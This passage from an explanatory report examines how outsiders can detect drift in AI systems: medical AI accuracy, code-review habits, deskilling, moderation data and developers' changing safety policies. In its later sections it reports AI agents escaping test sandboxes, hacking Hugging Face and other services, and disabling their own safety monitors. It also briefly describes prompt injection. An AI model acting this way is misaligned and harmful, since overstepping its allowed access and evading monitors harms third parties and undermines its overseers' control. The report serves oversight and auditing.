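Definitions also change within one hospital. Rotalinti and colleagues use the term "target drift" for a change in the distribution of correct answers, which can occur because the disease has become more common or because staff have started to label it differently. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts a week, and 30 of those patients meet the hospital's definition of sepsis. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition that only 20 of them meet, the share of correct alerts falls from 30% to 20%, although neither the patients nor the model has changed. An auditor who works from diagnosis codes should look for the dates on which the coding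 rules changed. In 2015, for example, the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases.

#### Pooling results across hospitals

A single hospital may have too few cases to notice an AI system getting worse. Suppose a system that looks for bleeding in brain scans normally misses 5% of bleeds, and the rate doubles to 10%. A hospital with 20 bleeds a month would expect its monthly misses to rise from one to two, but even at the old rate it would have two or more in about a quarter of months. Across 50 such hospitals, misses would rise from about 50 a month to 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

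The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs a registry called Assess-AI that pools data from hospitals. Hospitals send it the AI's output, information about the scan and the patient, and the radiologist's report. The registry compares the AI's finding with the radiologist's, and a hospital can then see whether its results differ from those at other hospitals.

Pooling can also help locate the cause. If agreement between the AI and the radiologists falls at every hospital that installed a new version, the vendor's update is the likely cause. If it falls only where hospitals use one brand of scanner, the images have probably changed, as they did in the mammography case. A hospital working alone would see the same fall in both situations. Like the Australian hip registry, Assess-AI can compare products under similar conditions, but it covers only hospitals that choose to join.

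The registry also uses the radiologist's reading as the standard. A cancer that both the radiologist and the AI miss counts as agreement, and a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may be more likely to accept it. The registry would detect these errors only if someone added later evidence, such as a biopsy or a cancer diagnosed the following year. Outside auditors also face a problem of access because the hospitals and the College control the data.

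### What the device database misses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

Many AI failures don't look like device malfunctions. If an AI system and a radiologist both overlook a tumour, the software has run normally, and months may pass before anyone notices the mistake. Even then, the hospital may treat it as the radiologist's error. The database therefore tends to include scanners that stop working but omit the gradual losses of accuracy that an auditor looking for drift wants to find.

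In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. An auditor would greatly overstate the number of AI failures by counting all 429 reports, but might miss many by counting only the clear cases.

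In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of the hundreds of cleared products. The lack of reports about the others doesn't show that they are safe, because some companies may report more thoroughly and some devices have far more users. Patients can also notice and report a blood glucose reading that looks wrong, but few know which software analyzed their scan.

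The proportional reporting ratio used for medicines could help adjust for differences in how widely people use each device, but it can't reveal failures that nobody reports. MAUDE would be more useful for detecting drift if every report included the software version. An auditor could then see whether complaints began with a particular release, as Waymo could with its cars.

### Engagement counts on X

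Social media platforms publish some data about the effects of their algorithms as part of the product. On X, formerly Twitter, anyone can see how many views, likes and reposts a public post has. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) used these counts to look for a structural break in engagement with posts by Elon Musk, who owns X, and by other prominent political accounts. A structural break is a date after which a series of numbers follows a different pattern.

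Graham and Andrejevic found a shift in engagement with Elon Musk's posts on X around 13 July 2024. After that date, views of his posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for the comparison accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or reposts in the same way. Graham and Andrejevic suggested that X might have changed its algorithm to favour these accounts.

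The date is also the main reason for doubt. On 13 July a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump the same day. The Republican convention began two days later. Many people would have become more interested in Musk's posts that week even if X had changed nothing. X's algorithm promotes posts that attract engagement, so this interest could have increased views further without any change to the algorithm.

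The figures for Musk fit this explanation fairly well. If views rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, reposts per view rose by about 42% (3.38 divided by 2.38). An algorithm that pushed his posts to less interested users would probably lower that ratio, though one that directed them to his supporters could raise it. The result for Republican accounts is harder to explain by enthusiasm, because views rose without a matching rise in likes and reposts. That could reflect a change in what X displayed, or a week in which many people followed the news without liking or reposting.

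X's own records could settle much of this, since they show whether users saw each post because they followed the author or because the algorithm recommended it. Outsiders could learn some of this by running test accounts with fixed interests and recording what X shows them each day. If Musk's posts had suddenly become more common in those feeds, the test accounts' behaviour could not explain the change, although X might still have been reacting to other users. An auditor would need to have the accounts running before the change.

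### Voluntary incident databases

The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI system. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news article. Editors decide whether to include it, and they group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that finds cases by automatically searching the news.

These databases are good for finding types of failure that an auditor hadn't considered, but they are poor at showing trends because the totals for past years keep changing. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, takes its incident totals from the AI Incident Database. Its 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition gave 233 for 2024 and reported this as a rise of 56.4%, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to 149, probably because editors had added older cases. Comparing the two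 published totals directly would give a rise of 89%.

More thorough reporting can make a falling number of failures look like a rising one. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful failures in one year and people report 5% of them, so a database receives 50 cases. The next year there are 800 failures, but journalists take more interest and the share reported doubles to 10%. The database now receives 80 cases, an increase of 60%, although failures fell by 20%. If interest fades in the third year and the share drops back to 5%, 1,200 failures would produce only 60 cases, so recorded cases would fall in the year with the most failures.

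An auditor can reduce this problem by counting only events that are likely to become public in any year, such as deaths that lead to a court case. An auditor can also search the same newspapers with the same terms each year. Both methods leave fewer cases to count, and court cases can come years after the failure. Austin's cameras avoid most of the problem because they film every bus route whether or not Waymo is in the news.

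## How do people's habits around the system change, and does it show?

Many AI systems are safe only as long as people check their work, and those people's habits can drift even if the system stays the same. Supervisors may check less as a system proves reliable, and workers may lose skills they no longer practise. The people a system judges may also change their behaviour to get a better result, which alters the data the system is meant to predict. Outsiders can measure some of these changes, but nearly every available indicator can also change for harmless reasons.

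### Checking less

A person who checks 20 of a system's answers a day finds about two mistakes a day if one in ten answers is wrong, but only about one every five working weeks if one in 500 is wrong. When mistakes are that rare, checking starts to look like wasted effort, and the pressure for efficiency that Rasmussen described in industry then leads people to check less. People may also check less because they have too much to check, which requires a different remedy.

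*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before the company accepts (merges) it. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

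| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes the company used to handle, about 39 received a comment from a human reviewer and 11 had no human review. By April 2026 it was handling 310 changes for every 100 before, of which about 65 received a comment and 99 had no human review. People were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed had increased ninefold.

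The decline in human review looks more like overload than growing trust. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers who had come to trust AI code would probably have skipped reviewing it more often. Late in the period the company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the decline came from policy rather than habit.

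The usual measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate fell slightly, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures do not capture defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain. They estimate that each developer reversed about 40% more changes than before, but total output rose by about 80%, so the share of reversals fell. A reversal also requires someone to notice a fault, which is less likely if fewer people are looking.

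### Reviews of public code

He and colleagues relied on a company's private records. On GitHub, anyone can see who reviewed a change to public code and what they wrote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares reviews in 2,135 AI-related repositories in early 2024 with reviews between October 2025 and June 2026. In both periods, people reviewed close to 80% of the changes without traces of AI tools, excluding those from accounts that submit changes in bulk. But reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines of those changes fell from 3.96 to 1.82. For changes with traces of AI tools, the figure in June 2026 was 1.44.

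Most of that fall comes from larger changes. The average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which few reviewers would discuss. Automated reviewers may also have caught small mistakes that people used to point out. To show that people are reading less carefully, an auditor would have to remove the generated files and compare changes of similar size and difficulty.

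The bulk accounts, which merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, seem to show a clearer decline, though a few repositories with huge numbers of these accounts' changes account for much of it. The share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. When repositories are weighted by their number of active contributors, the share was around 40% in both periods.

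#### How often do agents' changes go in unreviewed?

Studies differ widely on how often changes written by AI agents are reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes written by a person together with an AI tool had received no outside review or comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' changes had some review, but only AI tools had taken part in 58% of those cases. A person had therefore reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes. The figures imply that another person had reviewed at most a third of people's own changes in the same repositories, which is only slightly better.

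*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that maintainers were stricter with agents. In five repositories, 12% of ag


' changes that lacked outside approval were merged, compared with 61% of people's, mostly because human authors merged their own work. The figures imply that about 19% of merged agent changes and 36% of merged human changes lacked outside approval. In one project, a code deletion was merged under a human author's name, while the same deletion stalled when a bot account submitted it.

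The type of project may explain much of the disagreement, since a lone developer has nobody to ask for a review and a large project may require one. An auditor looking for drift should therefore follow the same projects over time, because a single figure from one set of projects can't show whether habits have changed.

Approval records are also imperfect evidence of human review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that GitHub can cancel an approval when someone edits the change afterwards, but only where a project has that protection. GitHub's AI reviewer can also approve changes, so an approval doesn't prove that a person looked. Human review may also go unrecorded, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

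Review time is even harder to interpret, because a short review may mean a careless reviewer or an easy change, and a long one may mean careful reading or time spent waiting in a queue. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were merged faster than people's on average, possibly because they were smaller and simpler. Yet changes from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review.

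### Losing skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors still performed some examinations without it.

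The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI in roughly the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for almost 28 years on average.

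The main objection is that the centres became much busier. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors in a hurry may miss more, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

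The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as would happen if they had just had an unusually good quarter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani asks whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months or had only changed their habits.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. This could be because they had lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered the later rates, both with and without AI.

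A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
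| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly from before the AI was introduced to after it was removed. The trial could have missed a small change, especially among the less experienced doctors, some of whom performed only a few examinations in the last phase.

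The two studies may both be right. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had probably got used to waiting for the AI's markings and could still search well once they had to. In a published reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors say their study was designed to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials.

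Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. An outside auditor could ask for both figures, or get them from a national registry like the one Pedersen and colleagues used, if the registry records whether the AI was on. If a hospital uses AI in every examination, it has no unaided results to report, and a loss of skill may go unnoticed until the system fails. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore suggest scheduling some routine work or simulation with the AI switched off.

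### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a lender's forecast can affect who repays a loan.

Suppose a lender has made 1,000 loans. Half the borrowers had at least £1,000 in savings when they applied, and 4% of them defaulted, compared with 12% of the other half. The lender starts to approve only applicants with £1,000, and people learn about the rule. Of the next 1,000 applicants, 500 have the savings as before, and another 200 borrow the money from relatives for a few weeks. The borrowed money doesn't make these 200 any more likely to repay their loans.

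The lender now approves 700 people. It should expect 44 defaults, 20 among the 500 real savers and 24 among the other 200. The default rate among approved borrowers is therefore 6.3% instead of the predicted 4%. The model's own rule has weakened the link between savings and repayment, even though neither the model nor the economy has changed.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the formula for a model's average error in such a setting:

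Risk(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the model, *Z* is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a fixed distribution *D*, but in performative prediction the distribution depends on which model is in use, so it is written *D*(*θ*).

If the lender retrains its model on the new loans, it will predict a default rate of 6.3%. That prediction will be right as long as applicants keep behaving the same way. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning that the model best fits the data it helps produce. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. The lender might make fewer errors by requiring six months of savings, which is harder to fake.

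A rise in defaults from 4% to 6.3% could come from a recession or from applicants faking their savings. To tell which, an auditor could look at borrowers who had held their savings for years. A recession would probably raise their default rate too, while faked savings would leave it at 4%. Faking would also cause a jump in the share of applicants with savings just above £1,000 soon after the rule became known.

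A model can also seem to become less accurate because people use its predictions to prevent the outcomes it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. If 40 of every 100 patients with an alert would have fallen ill, and early treatment saves 15 of them, only 25 alerts will look correct. A hospital that judged the model by that figure might switch off a useful warning. To find out whether the alerts help, it would need to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors did not see the alert.

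### Appeals, automated decisions and staffing

Social media companies use AI to remove posts, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to publish unusually detailed records about it. All but the smallest online platforms must give users a reason when they remove or restrict a post, and send a copy of that reason to the public DSA Transparency Database. Each entry records whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Platforms also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. The largest platforms must also report how many people moderate their content in each official EU language.

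**Automated decisions.** A rising share of fully automated decisions could mean that people check less, but it could also come from a wave of spam. If software decides 60 of 100 cases and then removes another 100 spam posts, its share rises from 60% to 80%, although people still decide 40 cases. An auditor should therefore count the decisions that involve a person, separately for each type of content. Platforms fill in the entries themselves, so the auditor also has to check whether a platform has changed how it uses the categories.

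**Decisions overturned on appeal.** Suppose a platform receives 20,000 appeals in a year and reverses 5,000 of its decisions, or 25%. It then makes appealing easier, receives 60,000 appeals and reverses 9,000, or 15%. The rate falls because more people with weaker cases appeal, and the number of reversals almost doubles because more people with good cases appeal too. These changes can both happen even if the platform makes as many mistakes as before.

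If fewer decisions are reversed on appeal, the system may have improved, or the staff who handle appeals may have begun to accept whatever it decided. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, but a person can approve a decision without thinking about it. To distinguish better decisions from weaker checking, independent reviewers would have to judge a random sample of cases, including cases nobody appealed. The DSA's transparency database doesn't contain the posts, so the reviewers would have to get them from the platform or its users.

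**Staffing.** The number of moderators is hard to interpret without their workload. If 500 people each work 150 hours a month and together handle a million cases, they have 4.5 minutes per case. If 300 people working the same hours handle 900,000 cases, they have 3 minutes. Better tools might make 3 minutes enough. But if software has taken over the easy cases, the remaining ones should need more time on average, so the fall would be more worrying. An auditor would need to know how the mix of cases has changed, and whether the platform has moved staff to a contractor and now counts them differently.

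### When less checking is reasonable

A company that checks less may be responding sensibly to a better system. Whether it is depends on how many mistakes get through:

share of work with an undetected mistake = *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Here *e* is the share of the system's work that contains a mistake, *c* is the share that people check, and *d* is the share of mistakes that a check finds. Suppose 10% of the work contains a mistake, people check 90% of it, and a check finds two-thirds of the mistakes. Then 4% of the work goes out with an undetected mistake. If people later check only half the work, the system's error rate must fall to 6% to keep that figure at 4%. At an error rate of 4%, the figure would be 2.7%, so the reduced checking would be justified. At 8%, it would be 5.3%.

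Review records can give an outsider a rough idea of *c*, but *e* and *d* need separate tests. To estimate *e*, experts can recheck a random sample of work, including work that nobody reviewed. To estimate *d*, they can plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers find. An outsider can recheck a public code project's work without permission, but needs the maintainers' agreement to plant mistakes.

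Code review also helps people understand what they are building, which an error rate doesn't measure. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would test understanding directly, but the auditors would need access to the company's staff and code.

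The number of undetected mistakes depends on the amount of work as well as the error rate. Output grew 3.1 times at the company that He and colleagues studied. If the rate of undetected mistakes fell from 4% to 2.7% during such growth, their number would still roughly double, because 100 pieces of work with 4 undetected mistakes would become 310 pieces with about 8.

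## Can lowered safety standards at a developer be seen from outside?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were repeating NASA's mistake. They warn customers that a model's output may be wrong or controlled by an attacker, and then ship products that rely on that output. An attacker can control the output through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

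As Willison (2025) summarizes the argument, vendors let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so vendors and customers relax, stop having people check, and end up mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

Lowered safety standards at a developer are an example of the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA only if the developer had a safety standard of its own, departed from it, explained the departure away, and then treated the departure as the baseline for later decisions.

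Rehberger's argument is weakest in identifying a standard that vendors have departed from. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes sets no limit on errors, so no error rate could breach it. At NASA, however, the first burnt O-ring was a clear departure from the standard. Rehberger's argument is easier to test if a vendor has written down a specific rule, such as that its assistant always asks before it sends an email or spends money. An auditor could then install each release and count the kinds of action that still need approval by default. If the count fell from 12 to 5 in a year, and the vendor had published no tests to justify the change, Rehberger's argument would probably hold for that product.

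### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record of changes. It sets out which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) lists the earlier versions on a public page, some with a redline (a copy that marks every change), and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them after mid-February 2026.

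In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. This case meets all four conditions. Anthropic had a rule, missed it, gave a reason (the extra days had produced better tests) and adopted a looser rule, doubling a limit it had overrun by about 3%. The reason is sensible, though, because hurried tests can underestimate a model's abilities, and Anthropic had found that the short interval made its teams test often instead of thoroughly.

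In the same review, Anthropic admitted that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin its policy required for a sixfold increase in scale. It said that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence, which may well be true, but replacing the margin with a requirement for informal estimates left outsiders without a number to check.

In May 2025, Anthropic revised ASL-3, a set of safeguards against the misuse and theft of more dangerous models. The security rules already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. From 14 May, they didn't require protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put ASL-3 into force the same month. It argues in the changelog that the main danger from weapons comes from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal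 a model add little to it. Outside experts can judge that reasoning, but they can't tell whether Anthropic would have failed the stricter version, so they can't say whether the change was a way of avoiding a breach.

#### The pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

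Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for its policy change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done little about AI safety, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a press statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

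Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a "highly capable" model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't. The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if AI has dramatically sped up AI progress.

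Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also found that the old commitment had been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An auditor who compared the two texts in October 2024 would have seen a sign of weakening 16 months before the headlines. Anthropic's changelog doesn't list the footnote among the second version's notable changes, so the auditor would have had to read the full policies.

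Many people had taken the commitment to be firm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. However, PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the system only "implicitly requires" a pause.

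Anthropic openly decided to promise less in future when it removed the commitment. There is no public evidence that it had breached the commitment before then, so this isn't normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense. Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old rule could have encouraged a less visible kind of drift. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one.

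#### A threshold that was getting close

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold called AI R&D-4, a change that drew less attention. Under the old policy, a model would cross this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that it had with confidence. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Its only remaining threshold for automated research was one that Anthropic had previously used for the level above AI R&D-4.

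Anthropic has reworded that threshold twice since February. In April it specified that AI must double the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if that pace stays constant, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Both changes can fairly be called clarifications, but they exclude cases that a reader of the February text might have included.

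Other changes tightened the policy. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 added Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all the company's public models every three to six months. In April 2026, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, demand outside reviews of these reports. In July, it began to require public notice of every redaction. However, it also stopped promising the full text to all staff with regular clearance, and at least 200 employees now receive it. An auditor who recorded only the loosened rules would get a misleading picture of the policy.

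### Late reports and transparency scores

Auditors can measure how late a safety report is by comparing its publication date with the model's release date, both of which are public. Suppose a company promises to publish each report on release day and does so three times, but publishes the next report 10 days late and the one after that 24 days late. An auditor can see that the delays are growing and check whether the company explains them or changes its promise. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar deadline, which a gap of seven months would break. The time spent on testing before release is harder to measure because the public usually learns only when the testing ended.

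*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rated 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models and found an average score of 40.69 out of 100. An auditor shouldn't track the whole industry by comparing that average with an earlier year's, because the Index team designed new indicators for 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed.

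New indicators can lower a company's score even if it still publishes everything it did before. Suppose a company meets 60 of 100 indicators, and the Index replaces 30 of those 60 with harder ones, of which the company meets 10. Its score falls from 60 to 40.

The average also depends on which companies are included. Without IBM, which scored 95 in 2025, the average for the other 12 companies would have been about 36, more than four points lower. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the Index. The Index team prepared the other six reports, which may lack information that the companies could have supplied. To look for a real decline, an auditor would have to rescore the same companies on the indicators that both editions share. Even then, the auditor would be measuring openness, and a company can be open about weak safeguards.

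### Agents that got out

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

The table lists cases with usable dates. The Anthropic dates come from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report. The June cases come from *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), and the four other services come from *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026). The timing of the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune's coverage.

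| What the agents reached | When | Who noticed | Developer knew | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Hospital data on a government website (OpenAI) | June | OpenAI | Months later | Mid-October |
| A cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | OpenAI | September | Mid-October |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
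| Four other services in the same incident (OpenAI) | July | OpenAI | By 30 July | By 30 July |

Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI stresses that it disclosed the incident the next day. That is accurate if the count starts on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. An auditor should record separately how long a developer takes to notice an incident and how long it then takes to publish. For the cryptocurrency wallet, noticing took at least nine weeks and publishing took another two to six.

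The people affected by an incident may also have to wait to hear about it. An agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June, and the government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Each organisation could in principle have told an auditor what happened and when, without OpenAI's help.

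#### The outage on 4 July

OpenAI had a warning a week before the attack on Hugging Face. According to its own account, agents had found ways to reach the internet, and by 4 July their activity had caused an outage on an internal server. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The attack began six days later. Workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had likewise treated clogged air filters as a maintenance problem.

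Vaughan's questions fit this case fairly well. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models in secure, monitored environments, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The agents' internet access departed from that. As for explaining it away, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Engadget that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' wishes, "largely as a research question". SiliconANGLE reports that the company classified another case, in which agents edited a wiki, as research instead of security. It took no outside attacker or corrupt manager for a serious fault to be treated as something to study instead of something to raise an alarm about.

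It is less clear that the lowered standard became the norm. OpenAI resumed testing after 5 July, but Forlini reports that after the attack it blocked its models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation. OpenAI would have had less reason to do that if it had fully accepted the risk.

OpenAI says it had already published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. An outsider who read those publications closely could have asked what had since changed in the test environment. But as with the O-rings, the relevant warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight.

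#### Are delays getting shorter?

By 16 October, OpenAI's public disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and the company had taken months to discover or disclose them, but the newest was only ten days old. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) covers two more incidents inside the company, on 3 and 6 October, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 October.

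The time a developer takes to discover incidents can appear to fall from several months to two or three weeks because a list compiled in October can't include an October incident that isn't found until February. Suppose a company always discovers half its incidents within two weeks and the other half after four months. In late October, its list would contain both halves for June but only the quickly discovered half for October, so the average delay would seem to have fallen sharply. To compare the two months fairly, an auditor would have to allow the same discovery time for each, for example by counting the June incidents known by the end of December and the October incidents known by the end of April.

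The list on the disclosure page may also be far from complete. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and according to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the page used the same definition, it listed fewer than a quarter of those incidents a month before the lawsuit. Some of the missing incidents could be ones that OpenAI found during that month or that never affected anyone outside the company.

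The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack and failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, that would be the clearest example yet of a developer departing from its own standard. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, but researchers' advice is not the same as company policy. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July.

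### Pauses and a shelved release

Some of developers' actions in 2026 are also hard to reconcile with a steady decline in standards. According to thezvi, OpenAI stopped training its Astra model for two weeks in August and held back a larger training run while it installed new safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "a good time to slow down". Anthropic announced the same month that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

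These decisions count for more than a statement of values because the company loses money and time in a competitive market by making them. But a company that makes them may still have lowered its standards elsewhere, as NASA did when it grounded shuttles for some faults but kept flying with damaged O-rings. Most of the pauses came after an incident, so they are better evidence of how a company responds to a failure than of how well it had been watching for one.

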